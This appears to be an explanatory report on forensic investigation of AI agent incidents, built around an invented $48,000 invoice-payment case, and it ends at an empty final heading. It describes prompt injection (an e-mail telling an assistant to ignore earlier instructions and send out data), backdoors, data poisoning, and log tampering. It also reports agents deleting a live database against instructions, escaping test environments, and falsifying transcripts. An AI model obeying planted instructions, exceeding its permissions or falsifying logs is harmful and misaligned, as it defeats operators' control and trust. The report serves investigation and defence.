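# Forensic evidence for telling an attack on an AI system from a malfunction

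## The possible causes and the evidence each would leave

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after an incident, to establish what the system did and why. When the incident did harm, much of the work is determining whether the cause was external manipulation, in which interference from outside the system causes the harmful behaviour, or a malfunction, in which the system does the harm without any interference. The answer affects who bears the loss and what the remedy is. Retraining a model, for example, does not stop an attacker who has stolen a password.

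In an invented case, a company runs an AI agent that reads e-mails from suppliers and pays their invoices. The finance team finds that $48,000 has gone to a bank account nobody recognises. The bank received a valid order under the agent's login, and at first that is all anyone knows.

Several different causes could have produced that same order. An e-mail may have carried a hidden instruction to pay a new account. A thief may have stolen the agent's credentials and sent the order directly. Someone may have altered the model, or a setting such as the list of approved payees. An attacker may have planted material in the training data long before the company started using the model. There may also have been no attack. The agent may have made a mistake, meaning that it caused harm without realising it, for example by taking an old account number for a current one. Or the payment may be a case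 of misalignment, in which a system acts against what its user or developer wanted and has the information to know it.

"Outside" here means outside the system, so it can include people inside the company. An employee who secretly adds a cousin's account to the payee list has also manipulated the agent.

### How an agent produces a payment

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program that lets a language model choose its own tools and respond to whatever those tools return. The model only computes text from text, using numbers learned in training, called weights. Changing the weights changes the model's behaviour. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, feeds the model input and carries out the requests in its output.

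The system runs in a loop, which Gruber and Hilgert (2026) trace from input to context to action and back in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. In the invoice case, the loop begins when an e-mail arrives. The scaffolding then assembles a context window, which is all the text the model receives at that moment. It contains the company's standing instructions, the e-mail, and perhaps the supplier's details from a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for relevant passages. Outsiders can interfere most easily at this stage, because anyone can send an e-mail. Instructions and documents reach the model together as text, and the model may treat words in a document as an order. Planting such words is called prompt injection. In a case study from *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), a user asked an assistant to read the latest e-mail about a project.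 The e-mail told the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and send the user's address data to an outside recipient, and the assistant did. Planted text in a retrieval store works the same way but lasts longer, since any later search can retrieve it.

Next the model processes the context window, often writing out some reasoning, and produces a tool call, which is a request to run an action, here a payment of a stated sum to a stated account. To interfere at this point, an outsider has to change the model. One way is to swap or edit the file of weights. Any change to the file also changes its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so the tampering can be detected if someone kept the hash of the original. The other way is data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data. This happens before the model file is finished, so there is no untampered version to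 compare it with. Either method can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase in an invoice.

The scaffolding then checks the request against any limits the company has set and sends it to the bank with stored credentials. An attacker can loosen those limits, or steal the credentials and send requests to the bank directly. The bank's response goes back into the context window, and the loop starts again. An attacker can also tamper with the information returned to the agent. For example, a compromised supplier look-up could give the attacker's account number as the supplier's, without containing any instruction to the agent.

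A transcript records one run of an agent, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and rate its transcripts as the richest evidence in the system. They found most of the agent's data, including credentials and settings, in one hidden folder, which makes it easy for both investigators and intruders to collect. They also warn that identical inputs may leave different traces because the model's choices vary between runs. A suspicious e-mail may therefore have caused an incident even if the agent handles it harmlessly in a rerun.

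### How the field has sorted the causes

Baggili and Behzadan (2019) proposed and first defined the discipline in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*. They listed questions for it to answer, including whether a failure resulted from malicious actions, and sorted the evidence by where it is found: in the training process and its data, in the machine that hosts the system, in the application's usage logs, or in the model itself. Their definition covers only failures of AI systems. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object in *FALC* that it leaves out systems that did not fail but were used as somebody's tool. Similarly, if a thief used the stolen password to send the order directly, the company's AI did not fail, and an inquiry into why the agent made the payment rests on a false premise.

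Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, ask whether the AI system caused the incident, and why. They had in mind systems that are "malicious by design", such as a sports-filming drone built to drop on one particular player. An investigator using their method compares how likely the suspect system and other models are to make the observed decisions. This comparison also works well for agents. If every comparable model would have paid the same invoice, the payment is no evidence that someone tampered with the suspect model.

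Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrowed from safety work in fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. Ezell and colleagues sort these causes into three groups. System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next, such as training data, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered in a particular job. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

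The worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an e-mail with hidden instructions extract confidential data. The scaffolding's failure to filter the e-mail is a system factor, and the malicious text in the inbox is a contextual factor. The model also made a cognitive error. It either failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or recognised the difference and complied anyway. The public advisories don't include the logs and reasoning needed to determine which happened.

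This scheme works well for an engineer who wants to prevent the next incident, but it does not separate attacks from malfunctions, because both appear in every group. The system factors include both poisoned data and merely false data, and the contextual factors include both planted instructions and vague ones. For that, an investigator needs the causes sorted by whether anyone interfered, along with the evidence each would leave.

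### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Traces it predicts | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **External manipulation** | | |
| Instruction hidden in an e-mail or document | The strange account number, or an order to pay it, in the context window before the payment; a change of course straight after the model received it | A complete record of the context window with no such text; the same payment when the suspect text is absent |
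| Stolen credential | An order at the bank with no matching tool call in the transcript; a login from an unfamiliar device | A tool call that matches the order in time, sum and account |
| Altered model or setting | A hash that differs from the original's; an unexplained edit to the payee list or payment limit | Hashes and settings from the time of the payment that match a trusted earlier copy |
| Poisoned training data | Planted examples in the training data; the same behaviour in untouched copies of the model whenever a trigger is present | The same behaviour in a model trained without the suspect data |
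| **Malfunction** | | |
| Mistake | An error with a source in genuine papers, such as a supplier's former account; reasoning that aims at the right payee | An account with no link to any genuine document; reasoning that acknowledges the payment is wrong |
| Misalignment | A clear rule against the payment in the context window; reasoning that notes the rule and works around it | Nothing in the context window from which the model could have known that the payment was unwanted |

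These traces differ in what they can prove. Matching the bank's order to a tool call is mostly a matter of comparing records. Staeves and colleagues hold that established forensic methods can show which actions an agent took and whether someone replaced a model during deployment. They think linking an action to the input that prompted it is harder and needs new methods. Poisoning may be even harder to prove. They write that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether somebody introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident in training. A provenance record, which sets out where a model or dataset came from and who changed it, can supply the missing evidence.

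Causes can also combine. A thief who has a supplier's mailbox password may use it to send the hidden instruction, leaving two break-ins to find. A planted instruction may also sit in the context window and have no effect. A missing trace is evidence against a cause only if someone kept a complete record that would have included it. Even complete logs can mislead investigators. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a log-based attribution method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases where the actual cause was a planted document.

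The model's written reasoning is relevant to nearly every row of the table, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. If the reasoning acknowledges a rule, that is strong evidence that the model had the information, but if it doesn't mention the rule, that is only weak evidence that the model lacked it.

Hindsight can also mislead an investigator looking for misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harm cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. Recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluator METR are consistent with this, as they are based on unauthorised or otherwise unintended behaviour, whether or not harm follows. An investigator therefore has to use evidence from before the loss,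 such as the company's payment rules as they stood that morning, to establish what the company wanted. Otherwise any bad outcome can be called "unintended" after the fact. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether the system had the information to know better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic model more and more evidence that the person it was attacking was real, and found that it carried on.

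### The default hypothesis

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes in its list of root causes the null hypothesis that there was no attack and the model caused harm while working exactly as built. Public incidents support starting with this hypothesis, even though a company that has lost $48,000 will be inclined to suspect theft. Wang and colleagues studied agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and 62 of the 72 with real-world harm had no attacker. Typically the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard.

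In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. A report on the incident listed the suspected cause as a database shared between the agent's development work and the live site. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident offline, along with a matched control that differed only in lacking the shared database. Even without an attack, current models wiped the live data in about half the runs with the shared database, but in none of the 15 control runs.

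The figure of 62 in 72 should be used carefully as a base rate, because undetected attacks are counted as malfunctions. A payment to a strange account also profits the account's owner, while a deleted database rarely profits anyone, so the chance that the invoice payment was innocent is probably lower than 62 in 72. The account number is another clue. A mistaken payment will tend to go to an account that already appears in the company's papers, since a number the model made up would seldom match an open account. How far such a clue should move the estimate depends on how likely it would be after an attack compared with a malfunction. An investigator can't make that comparison without first asking how an unattacked agent could have made the payment.

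People can also be at fault when there is no attack and no malfunction. Wang and colleagues cite a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) adds operators who give an agent a badly specified task or too much authority, and those who deploy one to do harm. At the invoice company, a clerk may have typed the wrong number into the supplier file.

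### What each investigator can reach

The invoice company is the operator, the party that runs the system. The model comes from a provider, usually another firm. Neither holds all the evidence, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that this matters more to an investigation than the type of AI involved. They distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access an investigator has the weights, the training data and the history of how the provider made the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment: logs, instructions, retrieval store, tool calls and settings, without the weights or training data. Black-box access means inputs and outputs and little else. (Schneider and Breitinger had used the same labels more narrowly, for access to source code, to a compiled model whose use of memory one can observe, and to outputs alone.)

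Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe how three parties would investigate one invented incident, in which a financial firm's agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider, with white-box access, links the steering to poisoned examples in the data used to adapt the model, and reports this with high confidence. The firm finds a suspect entry in its retrieval store, but the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the payment checks ran as configured, so the firm reaches only a partial account, with medium confidence. The regulator has only outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can show that the harm is systematic by testing a substitute model, but it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the original model or its inputs, and the provider has since updated that model. Each conclusion is sound given the evidence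 that party holds.

Real cases will probably be less tidy than that ladder of confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves say that methods for tracing behaviour back to training examples are often approximate and give indications, not automatic proof. Staeves and colleagues are more sceptical. They would start with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and examine the model only as a last resort, because they see no reliable way to analyse it. On that view, an operator with complete logs may be better placed to identify the cause than a provider with little more than the weights. The provider's access does clearly help to show whether the weights in use were the ones it released.

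In the invoice payment case, the operator could compare the bank's order with the transcript to test for a stolen credential, and search everything the model received for the account number. If the number appears nowhere, the model may have been altered or poisoned, or may have produced the number unaided, and the operator cannot tell which without the provider. The provider may truthfully report that its weights are intact and that nobody tampered with the model, but this doesn't establish what was in the e-mail. A regulator who can only send test invoices may never see the payment happen again. The operator and the provider also each stand to gain if the other is found at fault.

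The regulator in the financial case lacked an attestation, which is a signed statement of what was running at a given time that others can check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among the capabilities the field still needs, since without it an outsider can only assume that the model under test is the one that did the harm. By contrast, anyone can download, examine, run and alter the published weights of an open-weight model, but any logs from a particular copy are held by whoever ran it.

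Weights and training data last, but the company that first notices the loss usually cannot access them. It could have accessed the context window, but that is usually gone once the request ends unless someone arranged to save it. What an investigator should collect first therefore depends on both how long the evidence lasts and who can access it.

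## Preserving evidence before it disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first. RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, gives the usual order as processor state and memory, then disks, then archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that AI systems need their own order because the evidence comes from different stages of running and training a model and decays at very different rates. They propose nine steps, from the memory of the accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model) to the model's training records. The table applies these steps to the $48,000 payment.

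| Evidence, shortest-lived first | What it could show about the payment | Does it survive without preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | In principle, which parts of the text the model was drawing on when it produced the account number | No; the next request may overwrite it |
| 2. Context window | Whether the account number, or an order to pay it, reached the model, and in which document | Usually not; it goes when the request ends |
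| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Whether the order left the agent's machine; whether a supplier look-up returned a false account number | No, unless a capture was running |
| 4. Server memory, including the state of the scaffolding | Fragments of the context window; settings that differ from those on disk | Only until the process stops, and tools for reading it are immature |
| 5. Logs of requests to the model and its responses | When the scaffolding called the model, with what text, and which model answered | Only if logging was on |
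| 6. Retrieval store | A planted or outdated document containing the account number | Yes, but it changes as documents come and go |
| 7. Saved tool calls and agent memory | A tool call that matches the bank's order; an instruction that entered memory weeks earlier | Only if the scaffolding saves them |
| 8. Weights, including copies saved during training | A swapped or edited model | Yes, for whoever holds them |
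| 9. Training data and training records | Poisoned examples, or an innocent origin for the behaviour | Yes, but usually only the developer has them |

Accelerator memory is mostly a theoretical source of evidence. Its contents include the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun think recovering it usually requires tools installed before the incident. The context window is a much more practical source because it is plain text and the scaffolding that assembles it can save a copy.

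Nobody has yet tested the workflow based on this order on a set of real investigations, and where some items belong in the order depends on how a company has set up its systems. A log that is automatically deleted after 30 days can vanish before anyone touches the retrieval store. An investigator should therefore check the actual deletion dates before working down the list.

Those dates matter because people often notice harm late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A company that kept logs for only 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones before detecting the tip.

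### Who holds the evidence

For Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the central difficulty is that the longest-lasting evidence is usually the hardest for the victim to reach, even though it can often reveal the most about where a behaviour came from. The problem is greatest when the cause is inside the model, as with poisoned training data.

An operator can search its own records for hidden instructions and stolen passwords, which attackers probably use more often than sophisticated attacks on the model itself. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred simple methods such as phishing and credential theft to these sophisticated attacks.

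There is no standard procedure for getting the provider's help when the operator needs it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking early, since later updates may make the behaviour impossible to reproduce. The provider may have good reasons to refuse, because its evidence can contain trade secrets and other people's personal data. But in the first hours the operator only needs the provider to keep the evidence, which is easier to agree to than handing it over.

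### The first hours

Suppose the finance team notices the payment the same afternoon. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise an operator to freeze everything it can reach before it changes, and Pustozerova and colleagues list what a record of an agent incident should contain. Together with ordinary forensic practice, their advice comes to roughly this procedure:

1. Cut off the agent's access to the bank and alert the bank, but leave the agent's process in place for the moment.
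2. Switch off anything that deletes or overwrites data, such as log expiry, re-indexing of the retrieval store, and automatic updates and restarts.
3. Save every context window from the run, from the first e-mail to the bank's reply, along with any reasoning the model wrote out. The last window alone is not enough, because a planted instruction may have arrived many steps before the payment.
4. Copy the server's memory, if anyone has the tools, and then the file system.
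5. Take snapshots of the retrieval store, the agent's memory and the settings, including the standing instructions, the payee list, the payment limits and the version of each tool. For a store that keeps its old versions, a version number will do. Anything the agent can write to needs a full copy.
6. Record the model version that the provider reported at the time of the payment, and ask the provider in writing to keep those weights and its own logs.
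7. Compute a hash of every file, and keep the hashes where neither the agent nor its administrators can change them.
8. Log each transfer of evidence: who gave what to whom, when, and the hash on arrival.

The log of transfers is the chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it. If a copy of the payee list reaches a court with the same hash it had on the first afternoon, the court can be confident that nobody edited it in between. But the hash can't show whether someone changed the evidence before it was copied. If an intruder removed a line from a log that morning, the shortened log would still have a valid hash, and only tamper-evident logging that was already running could reveal the deletion.

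Snapshots have a similar limit. A copy of the retrieval store shows its contents when it was copied, which may be hours after the payment. If an attacker planted a false supplier record at nine and deleted it at noon, a snapshot from four o'clock will not contain it. The saved context window might, which is another reason to collect it first. The bank, the mail server and the agent may also run on slightly different clocks, so the investigator should note how far each is off before matching the bank's order to a tool call.

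All this copying gathers a lot of private material, since an invoice agent's context windows are full of suppliers' correspondence. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this conflicts with data-protection rules that require companies to hold no more personal data than they need. They distinguish between what a company must log to reconstruct an incident and what it should later disclose. They also consider an attacker who provokes an incident so that the report will reveal confidential information.

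### Stopping the agent without losing its state

A company has good reason to shut down an agent at once after a bad payment, because it may make another. But ending the process erases the server memory, and a restart may clear temporary files and overwrite settings an intruder had changed. Leaving the agent running can also destroy evidence, because it keeps writing to its memory and disk. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate the logs to hide what it did.

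For the invoice agent the conflict is fairly mild, because the agent can do harm through only one connection. Once the company has revoked the bank credentials, the agent cannot pay anyone. The operator can then remove its access to the logs, disconnect it from the network and, if it runs on a virtual machine, suspend the machine and save its memory to disk. These steps will not recover the contents of the accelerator memory on the provider's chips, but those were almost certainly gone before anyone noticed the financial loss.

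The choice is harder when an agent has dozens of tools or controls physical equipment, because closing one connection may leave others open. In those cases, stopping the harm has to come first, and the evidence will survive only if the system was already sending copies of its context windows and tool calls to another machine. A company can also build its emergency stop to save the agent's state before ending the process, if the delay is short enough to be safe.

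### When the provider changes the model

Unlike a disk in an evidence locker, a hosted model may change or disappear, because the provider can update or retire it without telling anyone. If that happens, the investigator can only test a different model from the one that made the payment.

Suppose an investigator gives the model the suspicious e-mail again a month after the payment, and the model ignores the instruction hidden in it. The instruction may never have had any effect, it may work only some of the time, or the provider may have since trained the model to resist this trick. Repeating the test can account for chance, but no number of runs on the new model will establish what the old one would have done.

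To close this gap, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want an attestation that ties an observed behaviour to the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They also list the things on which a rerun can depend. Taken together, these suggest that an attestation for the invoice payment would need to contain at least:

- the input and the output, or their hashes, so that the record is tied to this payment and no other;
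- a hash of the weights, because a provider can change a model and keep its name;
- the standing instructions, the tools on offer and the sampling settings, including the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in the model's choice of words;
- hashes of the retrieval store and of whatever the tools returned;
- the software that prepared the text for the model, and the route the request took, since a provider may spread requests over several models;
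- the time, and a signature that an outsider can check.

A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. An outsider would want proof of which model ran that does not depend on the provider's word. An attestation identifies the model but does not preserve it, so if the provider has deleted the old weights, nobody can test that model. An operator would do well to ask in its contract for both the attestation and a promise to keep retired weights for as long as a dispute could arise. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the weights itself.

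### What the US agencies recommend

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies. The US government responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA).

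The agencies' practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. The agencies put both in a single "Respond" stage, ask organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident, and want mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" as soon as someone detects a problem. The numbering therefore doesn't justify letting an agent do harm while responders copy evidence. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) joins the two practices with the word "then", which would put preserving evidence first when the two conflict, but the agencies' own wording is looser.

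According to Hoefer, the evidence work also includes reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, finding root causes and writing after-action reports. Some of the agencies' advice on preparation affects evidence too. They want an agent's network access to run through a monitored gateway, which could record traffic that would otherwise be lost. They also want single-use infrastructure where possible, partly so that agents cannot use it to coordinate with one another. Discarding a machine after each job destroys its memory and file system, so anyone who follows this advice needs to export the evidence first.

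The practices cover "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example, which seems to fit the invoice case. But a footnote classes actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so these do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. Whether the $48,000 payment qualifies therefore depends on what caused it, which the investigation has yet to establish. In the first hours, the company should preserve evidence as if it might be facing either a control incident or an ordinary cyberattack. The agencies acknowledge that the two can overlap.

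Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This objection has some support in the playbook itself, which NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, adding only that the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. The playbook does provide for outsiders to report incidents to the developer and for the developer to coordinate with affected parties, but the developer still holds most of the evidence, and victims depend on what it chooses to share.

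A month before Parnes wrote, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) had identified some of the same gaps. The bulletin, which reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. This suggests that NIST does not regard the October practices as complete.

Voluntary practices also conflict with a company's interest in keeping poor records. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, all of which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A legal duty to keep logs reduces that temptation.

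### What EU law requires now

The EU's AI Act contains such duties for the systems it classes as high-risk, but most of them do not apply yet. Pustozerova and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus amendments have deferred the high-risk requirements in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

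| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | No |
| 19 | Providers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months | No |
| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents | No |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

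The duty to report began 16 months before the earliest duty to log. Until December 2027, a provider may have to report a serious incident without having been required to keep the records that would explain it. Until then, a deployer who sees the incident also has no duty under Article 26 to tell the provider. It may even be debatable which systems the reporting duty covers during this period, because the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III.

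Article 73, as adopted in 2024, also protects evidence directly. A provider must inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It is less clear whether this rule covers a routine model update.

These rules probably do little for the invoice company. Paying invoices is not among the uses in Annex III, so its agent is unlikely to be high-risk. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that the reporting duty doesn't cover a compromised agent unless the compromise leads to a kind of harm the Act defines. Separately, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice for this duty recognises that nobody can fully reconstruct an incident afterwards.

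The logging duties will leave gaps even after they take effect. The Act does not say which details a log must contain about tool calls, writes to an agent's memory, or tasks that one agent passes to another. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory gradually, and the company may lawfully have deleted the logs of the first entries before anyone recognises the pattern.

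## Reading access and activity logs, and testing whether they are true

After securing copies of the evidence, an investigator can start to reconstruct the $48,000 payment from the logs. An access log records who signed in or used a key. An inference log records what the model received and returned, and an action log records what the agent's tools did. These logs are often kept in different systems run by different people, and each can rule out causes that the others cannot.

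| Record | Fields it needs | What a complete record can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| **Access log** | Time; account and key; device and network address; permissions in force; changes to settings and to the payee list | A login from an unfamiliar machine; an edited setting |
| **Inference log** | Time; run identifier; full context window; model version and sampling settings; reasoning and reply | An instruction hidden in anything the model read during the run |
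| **Action log** | Time; run and tool-call identifiers; tool version; the request as the model wrote it and as the software sent it; checks and approvals; result | A thief's direct order to the bank, if a tool call matches the order; an order by the agent, if none does |

No log of this kind can rule out altered weights or poisoned training data, because a tampered model produces ordinary-looking entries.

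Goli (2026) warns in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that agents using shared accounts or borrowed user credentials are hard to identify afterwards. If the invoice agent and two clerks use one bank login, the bank's records cannot show which of them paid. Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each part of the scaffolding, including its filters, so an investigator can see what each part did to the text.

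*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. If the model proposed paying the supplier's usual account, ending 2206, but the software sent the money to an account ending 9015, the change happened after the model had finished, and the investigator should look at the software. Separate fields also make searching easier. In one of the paper's simulated incidents, a text search for the safety check on an action returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry.

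Coarse logs can still narrow the list of causes. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe a research assistant that gave a user false information about a share price. The analyst suspected that the model had made it up, that someone had manipulated the web pages it read, or that someone had poisoned its document collection. The log held the research plan, the links visited and the requests to the model, and from these the analyst ruled out everything except the poisoned collection. (Clearing the web pages this way seems generous, since a list of links doesn't record what the pages contained at the time.)

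But the log could not show which of possibly hundreds of documents was the bad one. The analyst searched the program's source code and found 1,518 places where the content might have entered. One extra log line recording each file just before the program loaded it would have identified the document. Cai and colleagues built a tool that shortens this search, and it found the entry point in all eight attacks they tested. But it covers only programs that follow a fixed sequence of steps, and the invoice agent chooses its own steps.

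### Joining the records into one timeline

Investigators can match records more reliably by identifier than by time. OpenClaw, the assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, gives each user interaction a run identifier. It reports the start and end of the run, each tool call and the model's output as separate event streams. An investigator can compare these events with the transcript, and a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript. OpenClaw writes the runtime log to a temporary folder, away from most of its other data, so an investigator collecting evidence in a hurry can easily miss it.

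The bank's records won't contain the agent's run identifiers, so the investigator has to match the order on amount, account and time. A company can avoid this problem by having the agent put the tool-call identifier in the payment reference.

When investigators have only times to go on, an uncorrected clock error can mislead them. Suppose the bank's clock is five seconds slow. An order that reached the bank two seconds after the tool call will then appear to have arrived three seconds before it, which would suggest that somebody else sent it.

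A twenty-minute gap in the invoice agent's log could mean that no e-mail arrived, or that someone deleted entries. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an automated investigator for cloud break-ins that orders events strictly by when they happened and records each gap as an explicit entry. The investigator also leaves ambiguous events unclassified, because a blank is a smaller error than a confident misclassification and the analyst can see it.

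### The same payment in three logs

Below is an invented log of the payment, with the clocks already corrected, as it might look under three different causes.

| Time and record | Stolen credential | Hidden instruction | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06:58, inference log | No run in progress | An e-mailed invoice, with small print telling the agent to pay account 9015 and not to mention the change | An e-mailed invoice with no account number, and a supplier record from 2023 that gives account 9015 |
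| 14:07:29, action log | No payment call | Payment call: $48,000 to account 9015 | Payment call: $48,000 to account 9015 |
| 14:07:30, bank's access log | Login with the agent's key from an unfamiliar address | Login with the agent's key from the agent's server | Login with the agent's key from the agent's server |
| 14:07:31, bank's payment record | $48,000 to account 9015 | $48,000 to account 9015 | $48,000 to account 9015 |

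The payment record is the same in every case. The action log is enough to distinguish the theft from the other two cases, because it has no tool call that matches the bank's order. The investigator needs the inference log to tell the hidden instruction from the mistake, because the agent took the same actions in both.

Real logs can be more ambiguous. An intruder who had broken into the agent's own server would log in from the usual address, and the missing tool call might be the only sign of theft. With that much access, the intruder might also forge a matching tool call.

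To check whether the supposed mistake was planted, the investigator also needs the retrieval store's own access log, with the date of each change and the account that made it. If someone added the "2023" supplier record last Tuesday, it was probably planted.

### Detecting changes to a log

A tamper-evident log does not stop an intruder from editing entries, but it lets others detect the edit. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

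hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Suppose the payment call is entry 3. The software computes h₃ from h₂ and entry 3, then h₄ from h₃ and entry 4, and so on. If someone later changes the account number in entry 3, anyone who repeats the calculation will get an h₃ that doesn't match the stored one, and every later hash will differ too. Deleting an entry or swapping two also causes a mismatch.

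An intruder who knows this can recompute every hash from h₃ onwards to make the altered chain consistent. Investigators can detect this only if someone saved a copy of h₃ or a later hash before the edit, in a place the intruder could not reach.

Checking one entry against a trusted hash later in the chain requires every entry in between, which is slow and exposes a lot of unrelated activity. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash remains, called the root. A million entries need about 20 rounds of pairing, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

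To prove that the payment call is in the log, the company hands over that entry and about 20 hashes, one for the neighbouring branch at each level of the hash tree. The checker combines them step by step, and if the result matches the trusted root, nobody has changed the entry. The company doesn't have to reveal any other entry.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof. It also cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses Merkle trees to protect billions of website certificates.

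Bindschaedler and colleagues combined the two methods. Their recorder builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events, chains the roots together and publishes each chained root on a public blockchain. They then tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every swap, but missed edits and deletions of the very last entry, which has no successor to reveal the change. The Merkle trees closed that gap. (The result for the chain alone is flattering, because an intruder who recomputed the later hashes would have beaten it.)

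Only the published roots exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two histories, each internally consistent, and shows one to some people and the other to others. That could matter in the invoice case if the company gave its bank one log and its insurer another.

The whole system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with a plain log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly for parties who have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. The invoice company could probably just send each hour's root to its auditor. Keeping the roots on the company's own server would achieve much less because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, outsiders would still have to trust the operator.

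### What an intact log can miss

A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, including falsehoods. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can therefore write false entries with valid hashes. One of the AI-run intrusions of July 2026 involved falsified transcripts. Publishing the roots frequently protects entries written before the break-in, but does not ensure that later ones are true. A log can also be false without a break-in to the machine, for example if a compromised supplier look-up returns the wrong account number and the software records it.

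Bindschaedler and colleagues also explicitly do not promise a complete log, because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no entry and no sign in the log that one is missing. They suggest running the software that handles tool calls in protected hardware, which could attest that the software was an approved version. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it.

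Someone who holds every copy of the log and its hashes can rewrite the whole history. Publishing the root hash prevents this, but if the company loses the log entries, the root hash cannot restore them and proves little more than that a log existed.

### The agent's own account

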